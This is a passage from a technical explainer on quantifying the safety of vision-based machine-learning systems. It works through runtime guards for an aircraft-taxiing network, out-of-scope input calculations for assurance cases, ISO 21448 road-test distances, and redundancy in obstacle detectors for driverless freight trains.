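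These probabilities, the controller's rules and a simple description of how the aircraft moves make up a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The controller should leave the steering alone, but it turns the aircraft right with probability 0.266, mostly because the network estimates that the aircraft points left (0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256). The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right. It should turn left, but with probability 0.199 it goes straight on and reaches the far right. If it goes straight on again, with probability 0.172, it leaves the taxiway. The probability of this whole path is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.009.

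A probabilistic model checker is a program that adds up all such paths. Let p_k(s) be the probability of leaving the taxiway within k moves from state s, and let P(s, s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′. Then

p_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × p_(k−1)(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and p is always 1 once the aircraft has left the taxiway. With no moves remaining, p_0 is 0 for every other state. The program starts there and works up to the desired number of moves. The answer is exact for the model, unlike an estimate from random simulations, and for 30 steps it took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The size of the network makes no difference, because only its confusion matrix enters the calculation.

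The simplified model ignores any correlation between errors in position and heading, and between errors from one image to the next.

### What the guard catches

The guard consists of rules about the values of individual neurons inside TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of 5,554 images and a decision-tree algorithm to find combinations of values that occurred only when the network was wrong. One rule has eight conditions, such as one neuron's value being at most −0.998, and matched 755 images, all of which the network got wrong. They kept the rules that matched many images, and the guard rejects any new image that matches one of them. The check is fast because the network computes these values anyway.

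Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed (82.1%) and 1,983 did not. Among the images that passed, the network's accuracy was 76% for the heading, up from 70%, and 65.8% for the position, up from 62.4%.

The confusion matrices with and without the guard also give the guard's error rates. Without the guard, 7,775 heading estimates are correct and 3,333 are wrong. The guard passes 6,935 of the correct estimates and 2,190 of the wrong ones. It rejects the other 840 correct estimates, a false alarm rate of 11%, and the other 1,143 wrong ones, which leaves a miss rate of 66%. Both rates vary widely with the true heading.

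| True heading | Wrong estimates rejected | Miss rate | Correct estimates rejected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 774 of 2,287 | 66% | 723 of 4,748 | 15% |
| Left | 2 of 91 | 98% | 108 of 2,010 | 5% |
| Right | 367 of 955 | 62% | 9 of 1,017 | 1% |

These figures are a somewhat unfair measure of the guard, whose rules are meant to catch estimates that are off by more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading. The figures instead count a heading estimate as wrong if it falls in the wrong class, even if it is only 1 degree off, while an estimate that is 6 degrees off may still be in the right class. A rejection due to a bad position estimate also counts as a false alarm if the heading was right. For position, the published counts with the guard do not add up to 9,125, but the reported accuracies imply a miss rate of about 75% and a false alarm rate of about 13%.

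### How much safer the aircraft becomes

The published code for the Markov chains gives failure probabilities that are a third to more than a half lower with the guard, even though the guard misses two thirds of wrong headings.

| Failure | Steps | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 4 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far | 4 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 30 | 21% | 14% |
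| Turns too far | 30 | 25% | 13% |

One reason is that leaving the taxiway takes several mistakes in succession. On the path described above, the guard lowers the probabilities of the three mistakes from 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172 to 0.237, 0.149 and 0.111. Each falls by about a third at most, but their product falls by 57%. The guard also happens to be good at catching a particularly dangerous error. If the aircraft points right and the network estimates "left", the controller may turn it further right. The guard rejects 135 of the 211 images with this error, a miss rate of only 36%.

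These percentages are not hazard rates for a real aircraft. The model's steps have no fixed duration, so the results cannot be converted into failures per hour, and a single wrong command moves the modelled aircraft into the next position class. The model also makes the guard look slightly better than it would be in practice, because the modelled aircraft stands still while the system takes another picture, whereas a real one would keep rolling.

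### The chance of an abort

The guard rejects 17.9% of images. If each new image is an independent draw, the chance that M images in a row fail the check is 0.179^M. Păsăreanu and colleagues set M to 10, which gives about 3 in 100 million at each step, or one in a million over 30 steps. With M = 3, the chance is 0.6% at each step and about 16% over 30 steps, so whether the system is usable appears to depend on M.

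The paper presents the very small abort probability as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well. It could equally mean that the mechanism is almost never used in the model. Nearly all of the modelled benefit comes from replacing a bad image with a better one, which depends on the next image's quality being independent of the last one's.

In fog, it may not have one. If every image fails the check, the system aborts with certainty, whatever M is. Suppose there is fog on one taxi run in 1,000. The chance of an abort is then at least 0.1% per run, a thousand times the figure for independent images. In general, if r is the share of images that the guard rejects under given conditions, then

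chance of an abort at one step = average of r^M over all conditions

and this average can be far larger than 0.179^M. For example, let the guard reject 10% of images in nine conditions out of ten and 89% in the tenth. The overall share is still 17.9%, but with M = 10 the chance of an abort is 0.1 × 0.89^10, or about 3%. At the extreme, 17.9% of conditions could make every image fail, and then the chance would be 17.9% for any M. A count of rejected images cannot distinguish these cases. Designers need sequences of images from the same place and time.

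Aborting is the right outcome in fog. Conditions that cause wrong estimates without triggering the guard are more dangerous. Suppose a shadow makes every heading estimate wrong while it is in the picture, and the guard rejects each of these images with a probability of 34%, its average for wrong headings. The table compares the chance of an abort in this scene with the chance in two others, assuming that rejections within a scene are independent.

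| Rejections needed for an abort | Estimates always right (11% rejected) | Estimates always wrong (34% rejected) | Fog (all rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 34% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4% | 100% |
| 10 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.002% | 100% |

With M = 10, the system almost never aborts needlessly, but under the shadow it almost always ends up steering by a wrong estimate, because each repetition gives the guard another chance to accept a bad image. Raising M therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses, just as raising an alarm threshold does.

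Lasting conditions also affect the steering errors. If one shadow caused all three mistakes on the path off the taxiway, the probability of that path could rise from 0.9% to as much as 17%, the probability of the rarest mistake.

### Evidence that errors persist

TaxiNet's failures do come from conditions that last. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran a version of the system in a flight simulator more than 4,000 times, with random starting positions, weather and times of day. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55% of the runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the controller met the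 requirement every time, so all the failures were due to the network.

The aircraft consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It veered off completely near a crossing with another runway, where the usual markings were hidden. On cloudless afternoons its performance fluctuated, and Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the camera's view after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. None of these conditions goes away between camera frames, so a second frame would usually show the same problem.

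Once they knew the causes, they retrained the network on more varied images. The best version left the runway in 0.6% of runs, though it still failed at the crossing. This is a larger improvement than the guard achieves in the Markov model, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

### Confidence intervals for four steps

The probabilities in the Markov chain are estimated from a finite number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the chance of failure, at levels from 95% to 99%. The intervals were narrower with the guard than without it, but they cover only four steps because the program did not finish computing them for more steps within two hours.

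This program treats every transition probability as an unknown, whereas an ordinary model checker uses fixed values. It first derives a formula for the chance of failure in terms of the unknowns, and this formula becomes enormous as the number of steps grows. It then searches for the highest and lowest values of the formula that are consistent with the image counts.

The researchers left out every error that never occurred in their data in order to reach even four steps. For example, TaxiNet never estimated "right" in 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, but the 95% binomial upper limit on that error rate is 0.14%. In a smaller test with three steps, including these unseen errors hardly changed the interval but took 24 times as long.

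Another gap is that one confusion-matrix entry covers a range of positions, and the error rate may change within that range. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) widens each interval to allow for this. In a simulated braking test, 330 of 500 runs ended in a crash. The paper's intervals for the chance of avoiding a crash always contained the measured value, while a model built from point estimates never did.

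### Letting the conditions change

All these intervals describe only sampling error. The 2023 analysis assumes that the images in service come from the same distribution as the 11,108 test images, and that this distribution never changes. It calls relaxing the assumption "a challenging but important task for future research", and several of its authors have since worked on it.

In the most direct follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and made a confusion matrix for each group. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% in bright images and 54% in dark ones. They then calculated the chance of failure over 40 steps, without a guard, for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead in at least 90% of cases.

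| Lighting | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark throughout | 55% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 31% |

The last row corresponds to the original method and gives a reasonable average. About 43% of the images would have to be bright to produce TaxiNet's overall accuracy of 70%, and with that mix, 33% of runs under constant lighting would fail. But the average doesn't show the eighteenfold difference in failure rates between bright and dark runs, which an operator could use by taxiing with the system only in good light. Within each group, the model still treats errors as independent, so it doesn't account for a shadow that lasts through a bright run.

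Watson and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance of failure when lighting changes in an unknown order. If the chance of failure is at most ε in every stretch of 20 steps, then over k stretches it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The proof requires a set of acceptable starting conditions that every stretch preserves. The limit is conservative and grows quickly, reaching 40% after ten stretches when ε is 5%.

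Changing the controller can also change the inputs, because the aircraft then visits different positions. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, note that a confusion matrix, unlike an overall error rate, still applies after such a change because it has a separate row for each true state. In a robot navigation test from *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), changing one setting of the route planner raised missed detections from 54% to 64%, although collisions fell from 14% to 2%.

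Scarbro and Mangal's monitor uses earlier images as well as the latest one. It tracks the probability of each possible aircraft position, given everything the network has reported so far, and allows for uncertainty in the confusion matrix. It permits a steering command only if the command is likely enough to be safe. If no command qualifies, the aircraft is stuck, which is comparable to an abort. At the monitor's lowest-failure setting on a 20-step TaxiNet task, the aircraft failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%. A version that used only the latest image reduced failures to 8.5% but left the aircraft stuck in 91.5% of runs.

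The old confusion matrix may not apply at a new airport. To check for this kind of change, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, collect new labelled data and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. In a synthetic navigation task, this probability was between 65% and 78% when nothing had changed and zero in all ten strongly altered environments. They left out smaller changes, which they could not clearly classify as inside or outside the model's scope. The method needs labelled data from the new place, so it cannot warn of a fog bank that arrives during a run.

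Worst-case methods aim for proofs that hold however long a condition lasts or however often it changes. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a network to generate the camera image for any position and any physical conditions, such as lighting, within set ranges. A verifier then tries to prove that the machine stays safe under every combination at every step. In a simulated emergency-braking task with colour images, the method determined for over 80% of starting states whether the car was safe. The researchers used the taxiing task only to check how realistic the generated images were. A proof does not cover conditions outside the chosen ranges, so it covers fog only if the designers included it.

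## An assurance calculation that includes inputs outside the tested scope

A test in clear weather cannot show how often a vision system fails in fog, but if the machine will run in fog, its overall failure rate has to include those failures. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) propose a calculation for safety cases that adds up failures inside and outside the tested scope, in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. Their example is a camera system that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The system leaves that scope when the car crosses into France, or when Germany changes the design of its signs.

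Each stop sign the car meets is one demand on the system. The dangerous outcome is a missed sign with no warning. If the system gives a warning, the car can slow down or hand control to the driver.

An input can be unfamiliar to a network and still be in scope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's scope, but a European sign is in scope even if it is so rare that the network never learned it. Failures on the rare sign count towards the in-scope failure rate, and a test measures them correctly only if such signs appear in it as often as they do on real roads.

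### Deriving the inequality

The calculation needs five quantities.

- q is the share of inputs that lie outside the scope.
- f is the chance of a safety-related failure on an input inside the scope.
- d is the share of those in-scope failures that a runtime check catches.
- m is the share of out-of-scope inputs that the runtime check misses.
- g is the chance that a missed out-of-scope input leads to a failure.

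An input is in scope with probability 1 − q. It then causes an undetected failure if the system fails and the check doesn't notice, which has probability f × (1 − d). An input is out of scope with probability q, and causes an undetected failure if the check misses it and the system then fails, which has probability m × g. Adding the two gives

chance of an undetected failure = (1 − q) × f × (1 − d) + q × m × g

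Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst and set g to 1:

chance of an undetected failure ≤ (1 − q) × f × (1 − d) + q × m

The published version is lower by q × f × d because it subtracts the detected failures without multiplying them by 1 − q. In the published example, the difference is less than 4 in 10 million.

The true values are unknown, so the designer inserts cautious limits, which must be upper limits for f, q and m and a lower limit for d. Kläs and colleagues use 99.99% confidence for their test results and keep that figure for the total, but strictly, the chances of error add up. If each of four limits has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 0.04%, so the total holds with at least 99.96% confidence, even if the errors are related. A designer who wants 99.99% for the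 total can demand 99.9975% for each limit.

The inequality leaves out false alarms, so the designer has to add the harm from needless fallbacks separately. If the check raises a false alarm on 5% of demands and one needless fallback in 10,000 does harm, false alarms add 5 harmful events per million demands.

### How each term changes the test

Kläs and colleagues set a target of at most 0.2% undetected misses per stop sign. That rate would be poor for a whole car, but they expect other parts, such as a second source of information, to reduce the risk further. The table shows how high the test's upper bound on the failure rate, at 99.99% confidence, is allowed to be as they add terms to the calculation. The last column also allows for wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images.

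| Included in the calculation | Limit on in-scope failures | Limit with label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also 0.05% of inputs out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also a check that catches 30% of in-scope failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also a position check that catches 49.5% of out-of-scope inputs | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The limit in the first row allows fewer than 149 missed signs in 100,000 test images, or fewer than 64 when label errors are taken into account. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a missed sign. Label errors therefore account for half of the target, twice as much as out-of-scope inputs do.

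The 30% in the third row is the lower limit for a check that caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. The limit is so far below 42.5% because even a test with 100,000 images contains only about 200 failures on which to measure the check.

### An example per demand

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is out of scope, that the detector misses 10% of these, and that half of the missed ones cause a failure. Out-of-scope inputs then cause 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.000005 undetected failures per demand, or 5 in a million. Suppose also that the system fails on one in-scope input in 1,000 and that 5% of those failures go undetected. That adds 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 50 in a million.

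| Change to the starting values | In scope, per million | Out of scope, per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| In-scope failures twice as common | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Every missed out-of-scope input causes a failure | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Detector misses every out-of-scope input | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Detector misses every one and all cause failures | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 1% of inputs out of scope | 50 | 500 | 550 |
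| 1% out of scope, all missed, all causing failures | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 |

With the starting values, a developer should work on the in-scope failures, because halving them reduces the total from 55 to 30 undetected failures per million demands, while halving any one of the three out-of-scope numbers reduces it only to 52.5. In-scope and out-of-scope inputs contribute equally to the total when about one input in 1,000 is out of scope. If 1% of inputs are out of scope, even a system that never failed inside its scope would have 500 undetected failures per million demands.

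The detector's miss rate affects the result just as much. The image detector *TINS* missed 0.2% to 62% of unfamiliar images, depending on the dataset. With the other starting values unchanged, that range gives 0.1 to 31 out-of-scope failures per million.

### Which terms can be measured

Developers can measure f on a representative, correctly labelled sample from inside the scope. They can measure d on the failures in that sample, though less precisely. Neither measurement requires knowledge of inputs outside the scope.

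The miss rate m is measurable when a sensor can check the boundary of the scope. In the stop-sign example, half of the out-of-scope cases occur outside Germany, and a satellite position check catches 99% of those, which gives the 49.5% in the table. The calculation counts all the others, such as redesigned signs, as missed.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, show that such a check may cover only part of a scope. They studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their scope monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with six permitted ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. The scope also requires clear daylight, but the monitor can't check for fog because the dataset contains no weather records. A second monitor therefore looks for unusual brightness,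 colour saturation and detail in the image. Only 64% of the original 12,212 training images lay within the permitted ranges, and the researchers removed the rest.

Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a miss rate for detectors that judge whether an image looks unfamiliar. Developers have no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs on which to measure it, and theory gives no general guarantee. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence but doing the calculation as if they caught nothing. In the per-demand example, this assumption raises the total from 55 to 150 in a million, and out-of-scope inputs account for two thirds of the new total. The developer therefore cannot measure the numbers that determine whether unfamiliar inputs or ordinary errors contribute more.

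Calibration does not limit a monitor's miss rate on a kind of input that has never occurred, because there are no labelled examples of it. Schirmer and colleagues could limit their language-model monitor's miss rate because they had labelled examples of wrong solutions.

### Worst case, field data or expert estimate

A designer can set both m and g to 1, so that every out-of-scope input counts as an undetected failure. This avoids any claim about the detector, but it still requires a value for q, and the calculated failure rate cannot fall below q. If the target is 60 in a million and 100 in a million inputs are out of scope, no improvement to the network or the detector can meet the target. The method also gives developers no numerical reason to install a detector that may work well.

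Field data can put an upper limit on q. If 30,000 independent inputs from real operation all turn out to be in scope, the 95% upper limit is 1 in 10,000. Someone has to examine those inputs, because counting the detector's alarms would leave out the inputs it misses. Measuring the miss rate takes longer. The detector would have to catch 29 out of 29 out-of-scope inputs to show a miss rate below 10%, and if 1 input in 10,000 is out of scope, finding 29 would take about 290,000 inputs. Testing the whole system directly would be quicker, since about 54,500 independent demands without an undetected failure would show that the total is below 55 in a million. However, a system that only just met this limit would have a 5% chance of passing, and stricter targets need far longer tests.

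Field data also cover only the kinds of input that have occurred. If there are 100 kinds of out-of-scope input, each with a frequency of one in a million, together they make up one input in 10,000. After a million inputs, each kind has a 37% chance of not having appeared, so about 37 of the 100 would still be unseen. The detector's record on the other 63 may be a poor guide to how it will handle those 37.

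Kläs and colleagues therefore combine field data with expert judgement to estimate q. For the stop signs, they suggest using records of where cars have driven and how often signs have changed, and raising the estimate as time passes since the test. The experts should be pessimistic enough to justify the stated confidence level. But a person's claim of 99.99% confidence is not based on a sample, and underestimating q by a factor of 100 would turn the 55 failures per million into 550. Of the three options, the worst case is the easiest to defend for m and g, while q will usually need both data and judgement.

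### ReSonAte: updating the hazard rate during operation

An estimate made before release averages over all the conditions a machine may meet. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead recalculates the hazard rate while the machine is running. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which shows how a threat can lead to a loss of control and then to an accident, and which barriers can stop it at each stage.

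In their simulated car, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is the learned controller, which should slow down in time. If it doesn't, the second barrier is an emergency brake that uses radar. For each threat,

collision rate = rate of the threat × chance that the controller fails × chance that the emergency brake fails

and the program adds the results. Suppose the car meets two obstacles a minute, the controller fails on 10% of them and the brake on 20% of the rest that reach it. The rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 collisions a minute. The chance of at least one collision in t minutes is 1 − e^(−rate × t), or 3.9% for one minute. If the cameras become blurred and the controller's failure chance rises to 50%, the rate becomes 0.2 and the chance 18%.

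The program estimates the controller's chance of failure from the outputs of seven monitors. Six detect whether one of the three cameras is blurred or blocked, and the seventh is an OOD detector based on an autoencoder. Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulations to find how often the controller failed at each monitor output. Heavy rain makes the emergency brake more likely to fail because it adds noise to the radar.

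The estimates were compared with 608 simulated drives, in which the car had an average of 0.829 collisions a minute. The changing estimate fitted the observed collisions better than this constant average did, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7 (higher is better), even though the average was calculated from those same collisions. When the estimated rate was above one collision a minute, it tended to be too high. The test shows that the method can distinguish dangerous conditions from safer ones. It is not evidence that the method can estimate rates like 55 in a million, because a car that safe would provide far less collision data than one that crashes nearly once a minute.

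The method can also miss unfamiliar inputs. If the OOD detector gives a new kind of image an ordinary score, the program treats the controller as reliable. The failure chance for ordinary scores includes the detector's misses in the calibration runs, but only for the conditions that Hartsell and colleagues simulated. They also assume that the barriers fail independently and that the program has exact weather data. The version they tested gives no confidence limits.

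Even a correct alarm about an unfamiliar input is hard to convert into a hazard rate. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) note that nobody knows how far an unfamiliar image of a stop sign weakens a guarantee against collisions. They first prove a system safe under stated assumptions, such as a limit on sensor noise, and then have a monitor estimate the probability that each assumption holds. If two independent assumptions have probabilities of 95% and 90%, the proof applies with a probability of about 86%. They separately measure how far a monitor can overstate this confidence, because overstating it is more dangerous than understating it.

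### What ISO 21448 requires

ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main international standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles without any equipment fault, such as when a working camera system misinterprets a scene. It covers systems ranging from emergency braking to fully driverless cars. ISO (2022) defines an acceptance criterion as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". The criterion may be a number derived from traffic statistics, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres, or it may be qualitative. For an unwanted steering correction, for example, ISO suggests a comparison with a gust of side wind that drivers are known to handle.

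The standard has one clause on evaluating known scenarios and another on unknown ones, and both require an assessment of the remaining risk. It also has a clause on activities after release. According to ISO, the standard was due for revision from 14 October 2025, but the 2022 edition is still the published one.

None of this requires a manufacturer to calculate anything like the inequality. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) finds that the clauses on hazards, their causes and the test strategy allow a manufacturer to assess every risk qualitatively. The general standard for safety functions, IEC 61508, sets numerical targets, but Kläs and colleagues note that engineers currently apply them only to random faults and not to software. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical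 Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) finds only high-level principles for learned components.

An annex to ISO 21448 does contain an example calculation, which multiplies the rate of a dangerous behaviour by the chances that it leads to harm. Putze and colleagues object that several behaviours can cause the same harm, so their contributions must be added. They also object that the chances depend on the car. A system that works only behind another vehicle, for instance, is more exposed to ice falling from a truck. Their own formula adds up every combination of trigger, behaviour and hazardous event:

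chance of harm ≤ sum of [chance of the trigger × chance of the behaviour after it × chance of a hazardous event after both × chance of harm after all three]

The limit holds only if the designer has identified every combination that can cause the harm. Any combination the designer overlooks is missing from the sum, which makes the figure lower. The term q × m in the inequality of Kläs and colleagues roughly allows for such omissions.

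### Validating the remaining risk on the road

A long test drive counts failures from unfamiliar inputs even if nobody recognises what caused them. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, examine how far a car has to drive to satisfy a numerical criterion under ISO 21448. They use the standard's example of an emergency brake, which must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, and A is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre, the car must drive

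distance = −ln(α) / A

without a single needless braking. Suppose human drivers cause one rear-end collision per million kilometres. The distance is then 3.0 million kilometres at 95% confidence and 4.6 million at 99%. At the 67% that Betschinske and colleagues report from the standard's example, it is only 1.1 million. The standard sets no minimum confidence, so a manufacturer could shorten the test simply by choosing a lower level. Betschinske and colleagues warn that doing so without a good reason could look like negligence.

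A better justified way to shorten the test is to allow for needless braking that does no harm. If only one such event in ten causes a collision, the acceptable rate of needless braking is ten times higher, and the test distance needed for 95% confidence falls to 300,000 kilometres. The manufacturer then needs evidence that only one in ten causes a collision.

Another approach splits the dangerous behaviour into a trigger and a response, much as the out-of-scope term does. An emergency braking system may falsely predict a collision many times for each time it brakes. If the manufacturer can show that at most 1% of false predictions lead to braking, and that false predictions occur less than once per 10,000 kilometres, then false braking occurs less than once per million kilometres. With 97.5% confidence in each result, the combined confidence is at least 95%. Showing the limit on false predictions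 takes only about 37,000 kilometres of driving if no false prediction occurs.

The saving may disappear when the manufacturer tries to establish the 1%. That requires 368 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. At one false prediction per 10,000 kilometres, collecting them takes 3.7 million kilometres, more than the original test. Betschinske and colleagues discuss using recordings from older cars instead, but the manufacturer would have to show that the new system makes the same kinds of false prediction on them. Unfamiliar inputs present the same difficulty, because the rarer they are, the longer it takes to learn how the system responds to them.

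Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving, including simulation, staged scenarios and separate tests of redundant channels, and concluded that none can fully replace it. Road tests are also limited, because the routes must represent later use and a change of sensors can require a new test. The standard therefore calls for monitoring after release, including checks on whether the estimate of remaining risk was accurate. The manufacturer would have to compare the assumed q with what the fleet encounters, and search the recordings for out-of-scope inputs that raised no alarm.

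## Driverless freight trains with redundant obstacle detectors

Verifying a very low failure rate with test drives would take impractically long. If a train has several detectors that fail independently, designers can instead test each one separately and multiply their miss rates. Three such detectors that each miss one obstacle in 100 would all miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply this reasoning to freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. They conclude that such a train could already be safe enough to certify with cameras alone, provided that the detectors fail independently.

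Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, but people, vehicles and fallen trees can get onto an open railway line. The hazard in this study is that the system reports "no obstacle" when there is one. The tolerable hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour, or one such miss in about 1,100 years of continuous operation. This corresponds to safety integrity level 3, one step below the strictest, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision does. Gleirscher and colleagues take the figure from earlier risk studies because the European railway standards don't yet cover trains without staff.

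### Six channels and two stages of voting

The system has three modules with two channels each. Every channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. In each module, one channel finds obstacles with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing, although two differently trained networks are also allowed. Two copies of the same network would produce identical outputs for the same input, so comparing them would reveal only random hardware errors, as *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) explains.

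A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. If both channels detect one but report different distances, the module uses the shorter distance. A final voter compares the three modules and brakes the train as soon as their outputs differ. The train therefore continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

### From a 4% miss rate to the hazard rate

According to the reports that Gleirscher and colleagues cite, neither kind of channel currently has a miss rate below 2%. Their example assumes 4%. If the two channels fail independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles, or one in 625. The example also assumes that the train meets an obstacle or degraded images, such as those in dense fog, twice a day. With three independent modules,

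hazard rate = 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour

which is about 290 times lower than the tolerable rate. A Markov model of the channels and voters showed that sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result.

The paper gives a hazard rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour for a single module, but its inputs give 2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, or one miss in about ten months. Both figures are far above the tolerable rate, so the paper's conclusion that one module is not enough still holds.

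With six independent channels, the individual channels don't need to be very accurate. Even if each one missed 10% of obstacles, the hazard rate would be 2/24 × 0.1⁶ = 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still within the limit.

### Testing for obstacle types the network never learned

A network may detect people and cars reliably but miss every fallen sheet of metal. Plain random sampling reveals this failure only if the sample happens to include enough metal sheets. Gleirscher and colleagues consider plain sampling unsuitable for very small error rates and cite an estimate that confirming a rate of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ images.

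They propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to get every card in a set. For ten equally common cards, the average is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29. If the cards have different probabilities p₁ to p_n, the average is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_n x))] dx

In the test, the "cards" are groups of obstacle images that the network treats alike. The researchers find these groups by analysing the network's layers. The test then has four steps.

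1. Draw random obstacle images until every known group has appeared at least once. Repeat this many times to learn how many images are almost always enough.
2. If many images fit no known group, retrain the network and start again.
3. Otherwise, assume that one more group exists, with probability p_u, whose obstacles the network always misses. Calculate how many images it would take for this group to appear as well.
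4. Test that many images. If the extra group does not appear, conclude with the chosen confidence that no missed type is as common as p_u.

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) gives a related example with invented data that also includes images of clear track. Two large groups contain 96% of the images, and 330 small groups of errors share the other 4%. Covering all 332 groups takes 52,617 images on average. In the researchers' experiments, samples of 90,000 images always covered every group. The researchers planned five such samples, or 450,000 images.

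This is far fewer than 10¹³ only because the coupon test looks for more common errors, and the design relies on redundancy to make up the difference. If an unknown type makes up one image in a million, a tester needs about a million random images on average to encounter it, and about three million for a 95% chance. Counting the known groups at the same time does not reduce those numbers. Adding such a type to the example would raise the average from 52,617 to about a million.

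The test also cannot find an obstacle type that is missing from the image collection. According to Peleska and colleagues, no public collection of real railway obstacles existed in 2023. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025), a study of an automated shunting locomotive, warns that obstacles nobody considered during development may cause errors. It suggests basing the safety argument on generic volumes, so that developers don't have to prove that their list of obstacles is complete.

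### How many misses the modules may share

Suppose that a share β of each module's misses has a cause that makes the other two modules miss the same obstacle. The remaining misses are independent and contribute almost nothing, so

hazard rate ≈ 2/24 × 0.0016 × β

Setting this equal to 10⁻⁷ gives β = 0.00075. The system exceeds its tolerable hazard rate if more than about 0.075% of a module's misses (one in 1,300) are shared by all three modules.

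| Share of a module's misses common to all three | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times lower |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | at the limit |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times higher |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times higher |

Dependence between channels within a module is much less harmful than dependence between modules. With three independent modules, the system would meet its target even if the second channel in each module missed 26% of the obstacles that the first one missed.

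Channels can miss the same obstacles even if they do not influence one another. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises a theory by Eckhardt and Lee and by Littlewood and Miller that failures coincide because some inputs are hard for every version of a program. Suppose that 1% of obstacles are hard to see, such as a grey object on grey ballast, and that each channel independently misses half of these. If each channel also misses 3.5% of the other obstacles, its overall miss rate is still 4%. But the probability that all six channels miss a hard obstacle is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, and the hazard rate rises to 2/24 × 0.01 × 0.016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. The same effect appeared in the taxiing aircraft, where repeated camera images gave much less protection when fog or a shadow persisted.

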